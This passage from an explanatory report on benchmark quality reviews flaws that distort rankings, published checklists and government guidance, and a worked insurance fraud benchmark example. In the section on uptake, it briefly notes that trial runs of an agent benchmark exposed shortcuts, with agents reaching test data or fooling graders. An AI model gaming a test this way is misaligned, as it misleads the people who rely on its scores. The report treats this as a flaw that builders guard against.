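| Odd choice of classes or pictures | Small for image architectures trained from scratch | The real images are of another kind, such as X-rays |
| Heavy reuse of one test set | Small in classification | Possibly when systems predict a quantity instead of a class |
| Narrow task definition | Can be large | The same systems are better at the missing part too |
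| Metric that ignores an important error | Can be large | The same systems make fewer errors of every kind |
| Unequal tuning or preparation | Can be large | The true gap is larger than the advantage |

Careful builders often worry most about the first four flaws, but these do relatively little harm to a benchmark's rankings. A fraud benchmark made from somewhat old claims with a few random label errors could still lead researchers to better methods. One with the narrow definition would lead them away from detecting inflated bills, even if its labels were clean. Point-adjusted F1 was worse, because it could rank random numbers above real detectors. Agent benchmarks' heavy focus on programming may have a similar effect to a narrow definition, if methods that help with code don't help equally with other work.

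Builders can check for such effects before a benchmark becomes popular by running several very different methods on a second dataset that changes the doubtful choice, for example by adding inflated bills, and comparing the two rankings. The methods should include a simple, well-tuned baseline and some that the field has neglected, since a test with only past winners would have the same gap as the ImageNot experiment. A stable ranking is reassuring for research, but the insurer can't use it to estimate how much fraud the winning model will catch.

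## Guidelines and standards that already exist

Since 2024, researchers, government agencies and standards bodies have published more than ten checklists, guides and drafts about benchmarks that can help builders avoid these flaws. Most are voluntary, and the few enforceable rules apply mainly to documentation or to the developers of the largest models.

### Checklists from researchers

One of the broadest checklists comes from Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*. They interviewed more than 20 people, including policymakers and model developers, and borrowed ideas from fields that have their own benchmarks, such as bioinformatics and transistor design. The result is 46 criteria in four groups:

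- For design, builders should define the ability they test, explain how the task follows from it, involve experts in the subject, and report how well people and random guessing do.
- For implementation, they should release working code, the test data and a script that reproduces their published results.
- For documentation, they should describe how they collected the data, what the benchmark can't show and which licence applies.
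- For maintenance, they should keep the code usable and name a person to contact.

A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise. Reuel and colleagues consider an average of 10 reasonably good. They scored 24 benchmarks, 16 of them for foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks), with at least two team members reviewing each one:

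| Benchmarks | Design | Implementation | Documentation | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For foundation models (16) | 10.6 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| For other systems (8) | 11.2 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 10.6 |
| All 24 | 10.8 | 6.2 | 10.1 | 9.6 |

Implementation was the weakest stage. For 17 of the 24 benchmarks, the builders provided no easy way to reproduce the original results, and for another four they provided scripts for only some of the results. For 14 benchmarks, they neither ran the same model more than once nor reported any uncertainty. MMLU had the lowest overall score, 5.5, while GPQA got 11.0. The developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini had reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

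These scores mostly reflect how well a team has packaged and explained its benchmark. All criteria have the same weight, and 14 of them cover design, so reporting the score of random guessing can add about 1.1 points (15/14) to the design average, and bringing in experts can add no more than that. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that builders could game the system this way. They also left construct validity largely to specialists in each field, so GPQA's score of 11.0 isn't evidence that it measures scientific reasoning.

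Bean and colleagues focus on construct validity. They turned the problems in their review of 445 benchmarks into a checklist for future builders, which also exists as an interactive web page. It has eight parts:

1. Define the phenomenon, including its scope and sub-abilities.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, for example by checking how much the output format affects scores.
3. Build a dataset that represents the task.
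4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by holding some items back.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity.

The part about reused data addresses a common practice, since 38% of the benchmarks in the review drew on existing benchmarks or exams. Error analysis takes little effort and could reveal faults that the other parts miss. If the insurer read the frauds that a model failed to flag and found that most involved blurry scans, it would know that the score partly measures how well the model reads scans.

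Agent benchmarks need extra checks. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., NeurIPS 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items on task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Which items apply depends on how the benchmark works. For example, builders have to handle negations if they search an agent's answer for a phrase, and have to show that their tests are good enough if they run the agent's code. Every builder should prevent the agent from accessing the answers and clear anything left over from earlier runs.

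When a fault is impractical to fix, Zhu and colleagues want builders to disclose it and explain how it affects the results. Few builders did so before the checklist existed. According to the team's conference slides, also titled *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, 80% of the benchmarks they assessed included no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design and implementation.

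Steunebrink's paper on agent benchmarks, from December 2026, has more to say about which tasks are worth including. It takes four positions:

- Tasks should have real value to business or industry.
- Experts in the field should write them, or at least specify them.
- They should be about as hard as the best current systems can manage.
- The results should show where a system fails, instead of giving only an average.

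Steunebrink also classifies the criteria in a grading rubric by what they examine, how the grader verifies them, how they turn into points and where they came from. Suppose the insurer gives a point if a fraud report names two documents that contradict each other. That criterion examines the written report, a language model could verify it, it is worth one point or none, and it came from a claims handler. Recording this for every criterion would help reveal problems, such as a rubric with no criteria from anyone with claims experience.

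The requirement of business value suits commercial agents, and Steunebrink's two examples are software engineering and management consulting. It is less suited to tests of safety or basic scientific questions, because those tests can be useful even if no company would pay for the task.

### Government guidance on running tests

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote the guide for technical staff who test language models and agents, whether they work for a developer, a customer or an outside evaluator.

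NIST took comments on the draft of AI 800-2 until 31 March. One response, from Princeton University, objected that the draft concentrates on capability and that accuracy isn't enough, and asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective. Reliability matters most for agents that work unsupervised, because an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten may still be unusable. NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version yet.

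Ten governments and institutions, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which had "AI Safety Institutes" in its name until it was renamed. In July 2026 the network issued *Best Practice*, a guide that builds on NIST's draft. The guide is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test other people's models, and it assumes that they will use existing tests. It explicitly excludes building tests, interpreting results and testing agents.

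Builders can still use it to learn what a careful user will look for. Before choosing a benchmark, evaluators should write down what it claims to measure and whether its construction supports that claim. They should read some of the items, check that the difficulty suits the models they plan to test, and consider contamination and the number of items. Several of the recommendations, such as measuring sub-abilities separately, closely follow Bean and colleagues' checklist.

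The guide is more specific about running tests. The International Network wants graders to use the same criteria for every model, but lets evaluators adapt the prompts to each model if they want to know the most it can do. It says evaluators should record which company served the model, because providers can run the same model with different context lengths or lower numerical precision. Answers may vary even at temperature zero because of how the provider batches requests. The Network also warns that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators towards testing abilities that are easy for a machine to grade.

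The guide recommends that evaluators try out different prompts on separate items from those in the final test, but this makes the final test smaller and its results less precise. As a starting point, the guide suggests two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. With the insurer's stratified sample, the final test would contain only 100 to 150 of the 500 frauds. For a recall of 68%, the margin of error would grow from about ±4 points to between ±7.5 and ±9.

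A footnote in the guide largely solves this by saying that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than the percentage. If the insurer used 100 frauds for tuning and kept 400 for the final test, the margin would be about ±4.6 points.

In August 2026, NIST released a different draft, AI 200-2, for organisations that want to build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, instead of using a one-size-fits-all test. NIST calls such an assessment a "TEVV-Athlon", after the initials of test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST (2026) invited comments from business decision-makers and procurement specialists as well as researchers.

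This is probably the official draft that best fits the insurer, because the insurer needs to know how models handle its own claims. A custom test is good for choosing a product. But if every insurer designs its own, nobody can compare the scores, so the tests are of little use for tracking progress across the industry.

NIST is still adding guides for other kinds of tests. In late November it asked for comments on its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers studies of how much more people can do with AI than without it.

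### A government test and an international standard

NIST also runs its own tests. In July 2026 it launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), for which it supplies the data, metrics and scoring. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the data are exclusive to the programme. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that AITE starts with models that can interpret images as well as text, and that developers can't see the test data in advance.

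This is close to DARPA's common task framework, with NIST as the referee. The programme removes many of the reasons why scores differ between papers in its three areas, because one organisation scores everyone the same way. It doesn't help with other subjects, though, and the quality of a secret test set depends on the referee's own checks.

In 2022 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification for measuring the performance of machine-learning classifiers. A technical specification ranks below a full international standard. ISO/IEC TS 4213 defines metrics for yes-or-no questions, questions with several classes, and items that can have several labels at once. It also covers leakage between training and test data, suitable baselines, and tests of statistical significance.

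The specification could settle some arguments about the fraud benchmark. If a paper names the exact formula from a common document, readers know whether an F1 of 0.42 or 0.98 refers to frauds alone or to a weighted average. The specification doesn't cover what a missed fraud costs the insurer, so someone still has to choose between the formulas. It deals with classification, so it is of limited use for essays, computer code or agents.

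A more general standard may follow. In 2025, NIST published an outline for a "zero draft" on testing AI. A zero draft is a preliminary text that NIST prepares before a standards body begins formal work. NIST intends this one to be an overall framework that helps people choose suitable tests and fits with current and future ISO/IEC standards.

### Rules that somebody can enforce

Conferences can enforce rules by rejecting papers. Since 2025, NeurIPS has required authors who submit a new dataset to its datasets and benchmarks track to include a description in Croissant, a format developed by MLCommons. A Croissant file lists the dataset's licence, files and columns in a form that programs can read, so other researchers can load the data without writing custom code. The rule addresses a gap, since Reuel and colleagues had found that hardly any of the 24 benchmarks they assessed came with standardised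 metadata.

For the fraud benchmark, the file could include the number of claims (2,000), which of them belong to the test set and which column contains the verdict, but it wouldn't show that 30 verdicts are wrong. NeurIPS also requires all authors to fill in a checklist, which includes a question about error bars or significance tests. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. Both rules therefore require authors to disclose information but don't set a minimum quality for the benchmark.

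Of the requirements in this section, only the European Union's come from a law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's obligations also apply to developers who don't sign.

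The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of the code's chapter on safety and security requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These duties fall on model developers, not benchmark builders. But a developer will find it hard to demonstrate external validity with a benchmark whose builders never said which cases it represents, so the code may create some demand for better benchmarks. The law also assumes that standardised protocols are available, but much of the official guidance that could provide them is still in draft.

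### Agreements, conflicts and gaps

| Part of the benchmark | Common ground | Main difference | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon and task | Define the ability first, then justify the task | Steunebrink requires business value, while the International Network also accepts tests of abstract concepts | How much evidence of validity is enough |
| Items | Cover the relevant range of cases | Bean and colleagues want a representative set, Steunebrink wants tasks near the limit of current systems | A minimum standard for sampling |
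| Ground truth | Validate automatic grading | Zhu and colleagues have separate checks for each kind of grader, Reuel and colleagues have one general criterion | The highest acceptable share of wrong labels |
| Metric | Choose it to suit the purpose | ISO/IEC TS 4213 defines formulas, the checklists mostly leave them to the builder | How to weight different tasks in one score |
| Uncertainty | Report it with the score | The International Network recommends calculating the number of items in advance, Reuel and colleagues score only the reporting | A minimum number of items |
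| Contamination | Take precautions before release | Reuel and colleagues reward accessible test data, NIST's AITE keeps its data secret | Who checks secret items |
| Protocol | Record versions and settings | The International Network allows different prompts for different models, AITE centralises the scoring | When to use identical settings and when each model's best |
| Upkeep | Keep track of versions | Reuel and colleagues score maintenance, Bean and colleagues don't have a part for it | When to retire a benchmark |

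The documents borrow from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Ten documents that recommend error bars, for example, provide less support for the practice than ten independent findings that error bars help. The International Network built on NIST's draft and refers readers to Zhu and colleagues for advice on agents.

How builders resolve the conflict over difficulty can greatly change a score. Model B catches 680 of the insurer's 1,000 frauds. Suppose every current model catches the same 500 frauds, and the builders remove those as too easy. Model B then catches 180 of the remaining 500, and its recall drops from 68% to 36%. The harder set is better at separating strong models, but it no longer shows how much fraud the insurer would catch. Builders can serve both purposes by keeping the easy claims and reporting results on the hard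 ones separately.

Advice to keep parts of a benchmark private is harder to reconcile with advice to be open. Ghosh and colleagues argue that other people can't easily examine or build on an evaluation whose methods, code and data are private, but the International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination. Bean and colleagues suggest holding back some items, which is a reasonable compromise. Reuel and colleagues give credit to builders who encrypt the test items or mark them with a unique identifier.

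The last column of the table mostly concerns amounts. The guidelines recommend that builders check labels, estimate uncertainty and justify the task, but they rarely specify how good the result has to be. A builder could find that 15% of the labels are wrong, report it, and still satisfy most of the advice.

Thresholds are hard to set because they depend on the benchmark's purpose. Reuel and colleagues mention a rule that a benchmark should reliably detect an improvement of 1%, but they didn't include it in their scores, partly because such considerations depend on context. If 1% means one percentage point, detecting that difference between two systems would take between 3,900 and 15,700 items, depending on how often the systems disagree. Most agent benchmarks can't be that large, and a buyer who cares only about large differences doesn't need them to be.

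Existing guidelines also give little advice on priorities. Few small teams can follow every recommendation, and the International Network calls it an open question what evaluators with limited resources should do first. *BetterBench* weights its criteria equally, so it gives no guidance on which to meet first.

### Evidence on uptake

Some builders do use the checklists. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of agents that carry out everyday requests with software tools, includes an assessment against all 43 items of Zhu and colleagues' checklist. It met 28 of the 33 items that applied, more than any of the five similar benchmarks it was compared with. The team also tested an agent that only gives one fixed reply, and it passed none of 397 tasks. An agent that did nothing had scored 38% on tau-bench's airline tasks.

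*Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the same checklist to a test of whether agents can improve published machine-learning methods. Trial runs had exposed shortcuts, so the final version keeps the agent away from the test data and has a separate agent calculate the score. The checklist also led the team to name the test's main gap, that no human researchers attempted the tasks for comparison.

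These examples show how a checklist can help, but the builders assessed their own work. The risk of bias is greater when they also choose the criteria. *CoworkerBench* (2026) compares how agent benchmarks document and verify their tasks, such as whether anyone confirmed that wrong solutions fail or tried to fool the grader. It gives itself full marks in all eight quality categories, while Vending-Bench, a simulated business, has none. The marks depend on what the team could find in papers and public files, so an undocumented check counts as missing.

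The criteria are sensible. One is that a failed check should count against an agent only if the agent could have known what was expected. The team often found that its own draft tasks broke this rule. Still, benchmark builders can now choose among several lists or write another, and specialized fields are adding their own. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements (2026)* used a language model to screen benchmark papers for their relevance to government work.

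Nobody seems to have measured how many new benchmarks follow any of these guidelines. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit found poor disclosure in agent benchmark papers, but some of those papers, such as the one that introduced SWE-bench in 2023, predate the checklists. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, but their review stops in 2024 and also includes papers that predate the checklists. Both findings are useful baselines for later comparisons.

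### Whether guidelines improve benchmarks

The most direct evidence comes from CVE-Bench, where Zhu and colleagues' checklist led to repairs that removed a 33% overestimate of performance. The effect is large, but it comes from a single benchmark that Zhu and colleagues chose and repaired themselves. A benchmark can also have faults even when it is built with a sound procedure. Three engineers reviewed each candidate task for SWE-bench Verified, and dozens of faulty tasks still got through.

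Comparing benchmarks that used a checklist with those that didn't would be misleading, because careful teams are more likely to use one. The *BetterBench* scores suggest how strong this effect could be. Across the 24 benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the design score and a combined score for the other three stages. Teams that did well on design therefore tended to do well on the other stages, before any of them had seen the criteria.

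A fair test of a checklist would give it to a random half of a group of teams about to build benchmarks. Experts who didn't know which teams had received it would then look for wrong labels, shortcuts and faulty graders in all the finished benchmarks. They would need to inspect the benchmarks themselves because ticked boxes would show only whether the checklist had changed the teams' documentation.

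## What a shared guideline could require

A shared guideline could begin by requiring a published one-page specification for every benchmark, with the same fields in the same order. This would be more modest than setting minimum standards. Readers could then compare benchmarks field by field and would notice if a field was left blank.

### A specification for the fraud benchmark

Here is the page for the fraud benchmark. The results of the label check are invented, like the rest of the example.

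| Field | Entry for version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Phenomenon | Telling from a claim file whether the claimant lied on purpose to raise the payment |
| Exclusions | Honest mistakes, fraud by garages or the insurer's staff, recognising customers the insurer has caught before |
| Target population | Car and home claims that private customers in one country will file with this insurer next year |
| Sampling | Random draw from 100,000 past claims: 500 of the 1,000 known frauds and 1,500 of the 99,000 others |
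| Items | 400 public claims for tuning (100 fraudulent) and 1,600 private ones for the test (400 fraudulent), with no customer or garage in both sets |
| Margin of error | ±4.6 points for a recall of 68%, if the frauds are unrelated |
| Labels | Two claims handlers, with an investigator for disagreements. Investigators reopened 300 random "honest" claims and found 6 frauds |
| Primary metric | Cost of errors in dollars: 12,500 × missed frauds + 8,250 × false alarms. Scoring program 1.0.0 |
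| Protocol | The file as it stood on the day the claim arrived, one fixed prompt, one attempt, no tools, one minute per claim |
| Baselines | Flag nothing ($5.0 million), flag everything ($9.9 million), a simple statistical model, a model that sees only the file type |
| Supported claim | "On this insurer's past claims, model X's errors would have cost about $1.2 million, counting known fraud only" |
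| Unsupported claims | "Model X detects insurance fraud", or any figure for other insurers, new schemes or fraud that nobody found |
| Upkeep | A named contact, and a review every January |

The weights in the metric convert test results into costs for all 100,000 claims. Each fraud in the test stands for 2.5 known frauds, which cost $5,000 each if missed, and each honest claim stands for 82.5 claims, which cost $100 each if flagged. A model that misses 80 frauds and raises 24 false alarms therefore costs $1,198,000, with a margin of error of about $210,000 either way.

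The label check found six frauds among 300 claims labeled honest. At that 2% rate, the 99,000 claims labeled honest would include about 1,980 frauds (95% interval roughly 900 to 4,300), almost twice the number the insurer knows about. A model that catches 68% of the known frauds could then be catching anything from 23% to 89% of all fraud, depending on how many of the hidden ones it flags, so the supported claim covers only known fraud. If the form had only included a question about whether someone had checked the labels, the insurer could have answered "yes" without revealing the problem.

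### What to share and what to leave to each field

A choice belongs in the shared part of the guideline if the right answer doesn't depend on who will use the score. For example, the shared part could set the formula for a confidence interval, which is the same for insurance claims and X-rays, but not the penalty for a missed case, because the consequences differ.

| Part | Every benchmark can share | Each field has to settle |
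|---|---|---|
| Items | How to draw and weight a sample | Which population matters, and which records are related |
| Labels | Reporting how many labels someone rechecked and how many were wrong | Who is qualified to check, and how many errors are acceptable |
| Metric | Tested code for common formulas | What each kind of error costs |
| Uncertainty | Methods and code for margins of error | The smallest difference worth detecting |
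| Files | A format such as Croissant | What each column has to record |

A general guideline could only require that some ground truth exists and that related records stay in the same split of the data. Each field can add specific ways to meet these requirements. For computational biology, Weber, Saelens and colleagues (2019), in *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking*, describe ways to obtain ground truth such as adding synthetic RNA molecules to a sample at known concentrations. Researchers in the field may also hold out whole chromosomes to avoid leakage.

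Weber and colleagues also grade how essential each of their ten principles is, which most general guidelines don't do. They give the top grade to four principles (purpose and scope, the choice of methods to compare, the choice of datasets, and the main metrics) and the lowest to publication and reporting. The grades are the team's own judgment, but a small group can use them to decide what to work on first.

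### The MLCommons ratings

In *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology*, Hawks, von Laszewski and colleagues (2025) catalogue scientific benchmarks by field and type of task, and grade them against a common list of criteria. They had found that many so-called benchmarks were datasets without a concrete task, or had code that nobody could run. Each entry gets up to five points in each of six categories: software, problem specification, dataset, metrics, reference solution and documentation. An average of at least 4.5 earns an endorsement, and 18 of about 75 entries reached it.

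The rules for datasets and metrics are:

- A dataset gets one point for each of the four FAIR principles (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable) and one for well-defined training and test splits.
- Metrics get three points if their definitions are complete, two if some details are missing and one if the definitions are unclear. They get two more points if they fully capture a solution's performance, or one if they partly do.

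To test whether a poor benchmark could score well, suppose a careless team builds a fraud benchmark from 2,000 court cases because the files were at hand. A fifth of the labels are wrong, the same garages appear in the training and test sets, and the metric is plain accuracy. But the team publishes everything neatly, with working code and a paper. Even a strict rater who gives no points for how well accuracy captures performance would have to endorse it:

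| Category | Careless fraud benchmark (invented) | ARC-Challenge | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Specification | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Dataset | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Metrics | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Reference solution | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Documentation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 4.67 | 4.83 | 2.50 |

A benchmark needs 27 of the 30 points to be endorsed and loses only two if its metric captures nothing, so it could still be endorsed. No points depend on how the builders chose the items, how many there are, or whether the labels are right.

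The two real entries in the table support the same conclusion. MLCommons' *ARC-Challenge (Advanced Reasoning Challenge)* page covers a set of grade-school science questions from 2018, which are well packaged but of little use for judging how good current models are at science. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. According to MLCommons' *FrontierMath* page, it got no points for its dataset because most of the problems are private. It got full marks for its metrics because "All questions in the dataset have a correct answer", although the raters couldn't see most of the questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page records that a new version, released in June 2026, dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

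The careful fraud benchmark would also lose points for keeping its test set private. If it got no points for its dataset, as FrontierMath did, its average could be at most 4.17. The ratings also differ from those of other checklists. MMLU and GPQA both average 3.83 here, while GPQA scored twice as high as MMLU in *BetterBench*.

The ratings still help scientists and hardware makers find benchmarks they can run, which was the main aim of Hawks and colleagues. Users can also look at the six scores separately. The endorsement is a problem because readers will take it as a sign that a benchmark's results are meaningful. MLCommons could require a minimum score in every category instead of an average, and add a category for evidence that the items and labels are sound.

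### Objections to a common standard

The careless benchmark illustrates the most obvious objection, that builders will tick boxes without thinking. Asking for numbers instead of a yes or no helps, because a number is harder to give without doing the work. An outsider can also repeat a check reported as "We reopened 300 claims and found 6 frauds." A team could still pick the easiest 300 claims, so a conference or repository would need to repeat a few of these checks itself.

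A standard can also preserve the choices of whoever wrote it. The TOP500 list still ranks supercomputers by LINPACK, a benchmark based on solving systems of linear equations that von Laszewski and colleagues date to the 1970s. Point adjustment, the rule that let random scores beat real anomaly detectors, could easily have become part of a standard too. A committee writing shared metric code in 2020 would probably have included it, since most of the field used it and nobody had yet published the comparison with random scores.

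A fixed measure has value because it lets people compare machines across decades. The TOP500 responded to concerns about energy use by publishing a second ranking, the Green500, alongside the first. A shared guideline could likewise add new metrics without deleting the old ones. It could also require that every metric be tested with random scores before it enters the shared code.

Cost is harder to deal with. Creating SWE-bench Verified took more than 5,000 task reviews by software engineers, and few university groups can pay for that. At the insurer's own price of $100 per investigation, reopening 300 claims costs $30,000, which is a much greater burden for a doctoral student than for an insurer. Von Laszewski and colleagues also list a lack of expertise in benchmark design among the main barriers.

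The guideline should accept "not measured" as an answer. A small team could then publish an honest page in an afternoon, and users could decide whether the missing checks matter to them. If the guideline made every check compulsory, large companies would build most of the benchmarks, including those that test their own products.

The last objection is that a standard encourages everyone to optimise for one test. Von Laszewski and colleagues warn that vendors may tune their hardware to a benchmark and neglect problems it doesn't include. This is a good argument against a single official fraud benchmark, but a weaker one against a common specification, which would make it easier for ten insurers to build ten benchmarks with comparable results. A developer would then have to do well on ten different sets of claims. However, the benchmarks would share metric code and perhaps prompts, and developers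 could learn their quirks.

### Versions and corrections

Any benchmark that people use for years will change. Iris, a small table of flower measurements, has been a standard test for classification programs for decades. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports that several versions with different measurements had been circulating for years before anyone noticed. In one of them, the petal length of the 90th flower is 5 instead of 4, so published scores on Iris may not be comparable.

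Longjohn and colleagues recommend a new version number whenever a data file changes. For the fraud benchmark, the number could also tell users what they need to redo:

- Version 1.0.1 corrects the documentation, and old scores stand.
- Version 1.1 corrects labels. The insurer rescores the stored answers without running any model again.
- Version 2.0 adds or replaces claims, so every model has to run again.

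Rescoring can change which model wins. For example, correcting the labels of the 30 unsuspected frauds would put model C ahead of model D. But the insurer can rescore the models only if it has kept every model's answer for every claim.

FrontierMath is a good recent example of a large correction. Epoch AI first rechecked a random subsample of problems and found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, it warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, version 2 corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The changelog gives the date and the counts, and the old version remains available as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

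Epoch AI warned users before it had a fix and kept the old version so that people can still interpret old scores. Both practices are worth copying. The gap between 5% and 42% may partly reflect different review standards, but the earlier reviewers also probably missed a lot, since these problems take a specialist hours or days. A low error rate from a quick check is therefore weak evidence that an answer key is sound.

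One way to avoid errors in an answer key is to have a computer check each solution instead. Epoch AI's *AI in math* page announces FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 mathematics problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Systems have to prove or disprove statements written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Because the problems were unsolved, no solution could have leaked into the training data, at least at the start. A mistake in translating a problem into Lean could still make an item invalid, and few fields have anything like a proof checker.

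Corrections also have to reach the people who use the dataset. The German Credit dataset is used to predict which bank customers are bad credit risks, and its documentation mixed up or misdescribed the codes for eight variables. Anyone who relied on it would, for example, mistake home owners for people who live rent-free. Ulrike Groemping traced the original papers and published a corrected dataset in 2019 as South German Credit. Because the name is different, people who download the 1994 original may never find the corrected version, and the original is still widely used.

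### When to retire a benchmark

Saturation, where the leading systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them, is the usual reason to retire one. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose an index for it. They compare the best score $s_1$ with the fifth-best score $s_5$:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}$$

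$R$ is the gap between the two scores divided by its estimated noise. If the gap is small compared with the noise, $S$ is close to 1 and the benchmark is probably saturated. By this index, nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks showed saturation, and it was more common in older ones. Benchmarks that experts assembled were less prone to saturation. Private test sets made little difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had one, so that finding is weak.

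The formula unusually has $\sqrt{n}$ where the usual standard error has $n$. Akhtar and colleagues chose it so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't look unsaturated just because of their size. For a benchmark with 1,000 items, where the top five models score between 93% and 95%, the index is 0.89, which they call high saturation. With $n$ in place of $\sqrt{n}$, it would be 0.03, which counts as low. When they made this change across their data, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories.

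The index is therefore better for deciding which benchmarks to look at than for retiring one automatically. It also doesn't show whether scores are near the maximum. Five models that all score 20% would get a high value too. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, since scores may spread out again as models improve.

OpenAI handled SWE-bench Verified in roughly this way. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. This led to an audit, after which OpenAI dropped the benchmark. The successor it recommended also proved faulty, so a successor should be audited before the switch too.

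When to retire a benchmark also depends on its use. If a saturated benchmark was a valid test, the systems have learned the task. If five models all catch nearly every known fraud, the insurer can buy the cheapest and keep running the benchmark to check that updates don't make it worse. Researchers looking for better methods would need a harder benchmark.

### Where to keep a benchmark

Someone has to maintain a benchmark after its builders have moved on. Many teams keep their data on a personal or laboratory website, which may disappear. Longjohn and colleagues, who help run the UCI Machine Learning Repository, one of the oldest dataset collections in the field, argue that repositories should take on more of this maintenance. A repository can give each dataset a permanent identifier, assign version numbers, require a named contact and collect error reports in one place.

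A shared guideline could also require documentation. The BUPA Liver Disorders dataset, for instance, contains blood test results and the number of drinks each person has per day, which is what a model should predict. Its last column only marks which rows belong to the training set. The documentation didn't make this clear, and several highly cited papers report models trained to predict that column instead. A required field for "what the model should predict" would probably have prevented this mistake.

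A withdrawn dataset also needs a permanent page. The creators of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures, withdrew it because it contained offensive content, and the catalogue Papers With Code put a warning and the reason on the dataset's page. Withdrawals are not usually documented this way. Longjohn and colleagues cite a study of six prominent withdrawn datasets in which the creators of three gave no reason. Researchers often keep using datasets after they are withdrawn.

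Repositories may not want this job. Zenodo and Mendeley, two popular ones, see their role as storage and don't review data. General repositories also lack experts in every field, so they could check that the fraud benchmark's page is complete but not that its labels are right. Longjohn and colleagues suggest volunteer curators who find suitable reviewers, as journal editors do, though they concede that nobody yet knows how to persuade enough people to take part.
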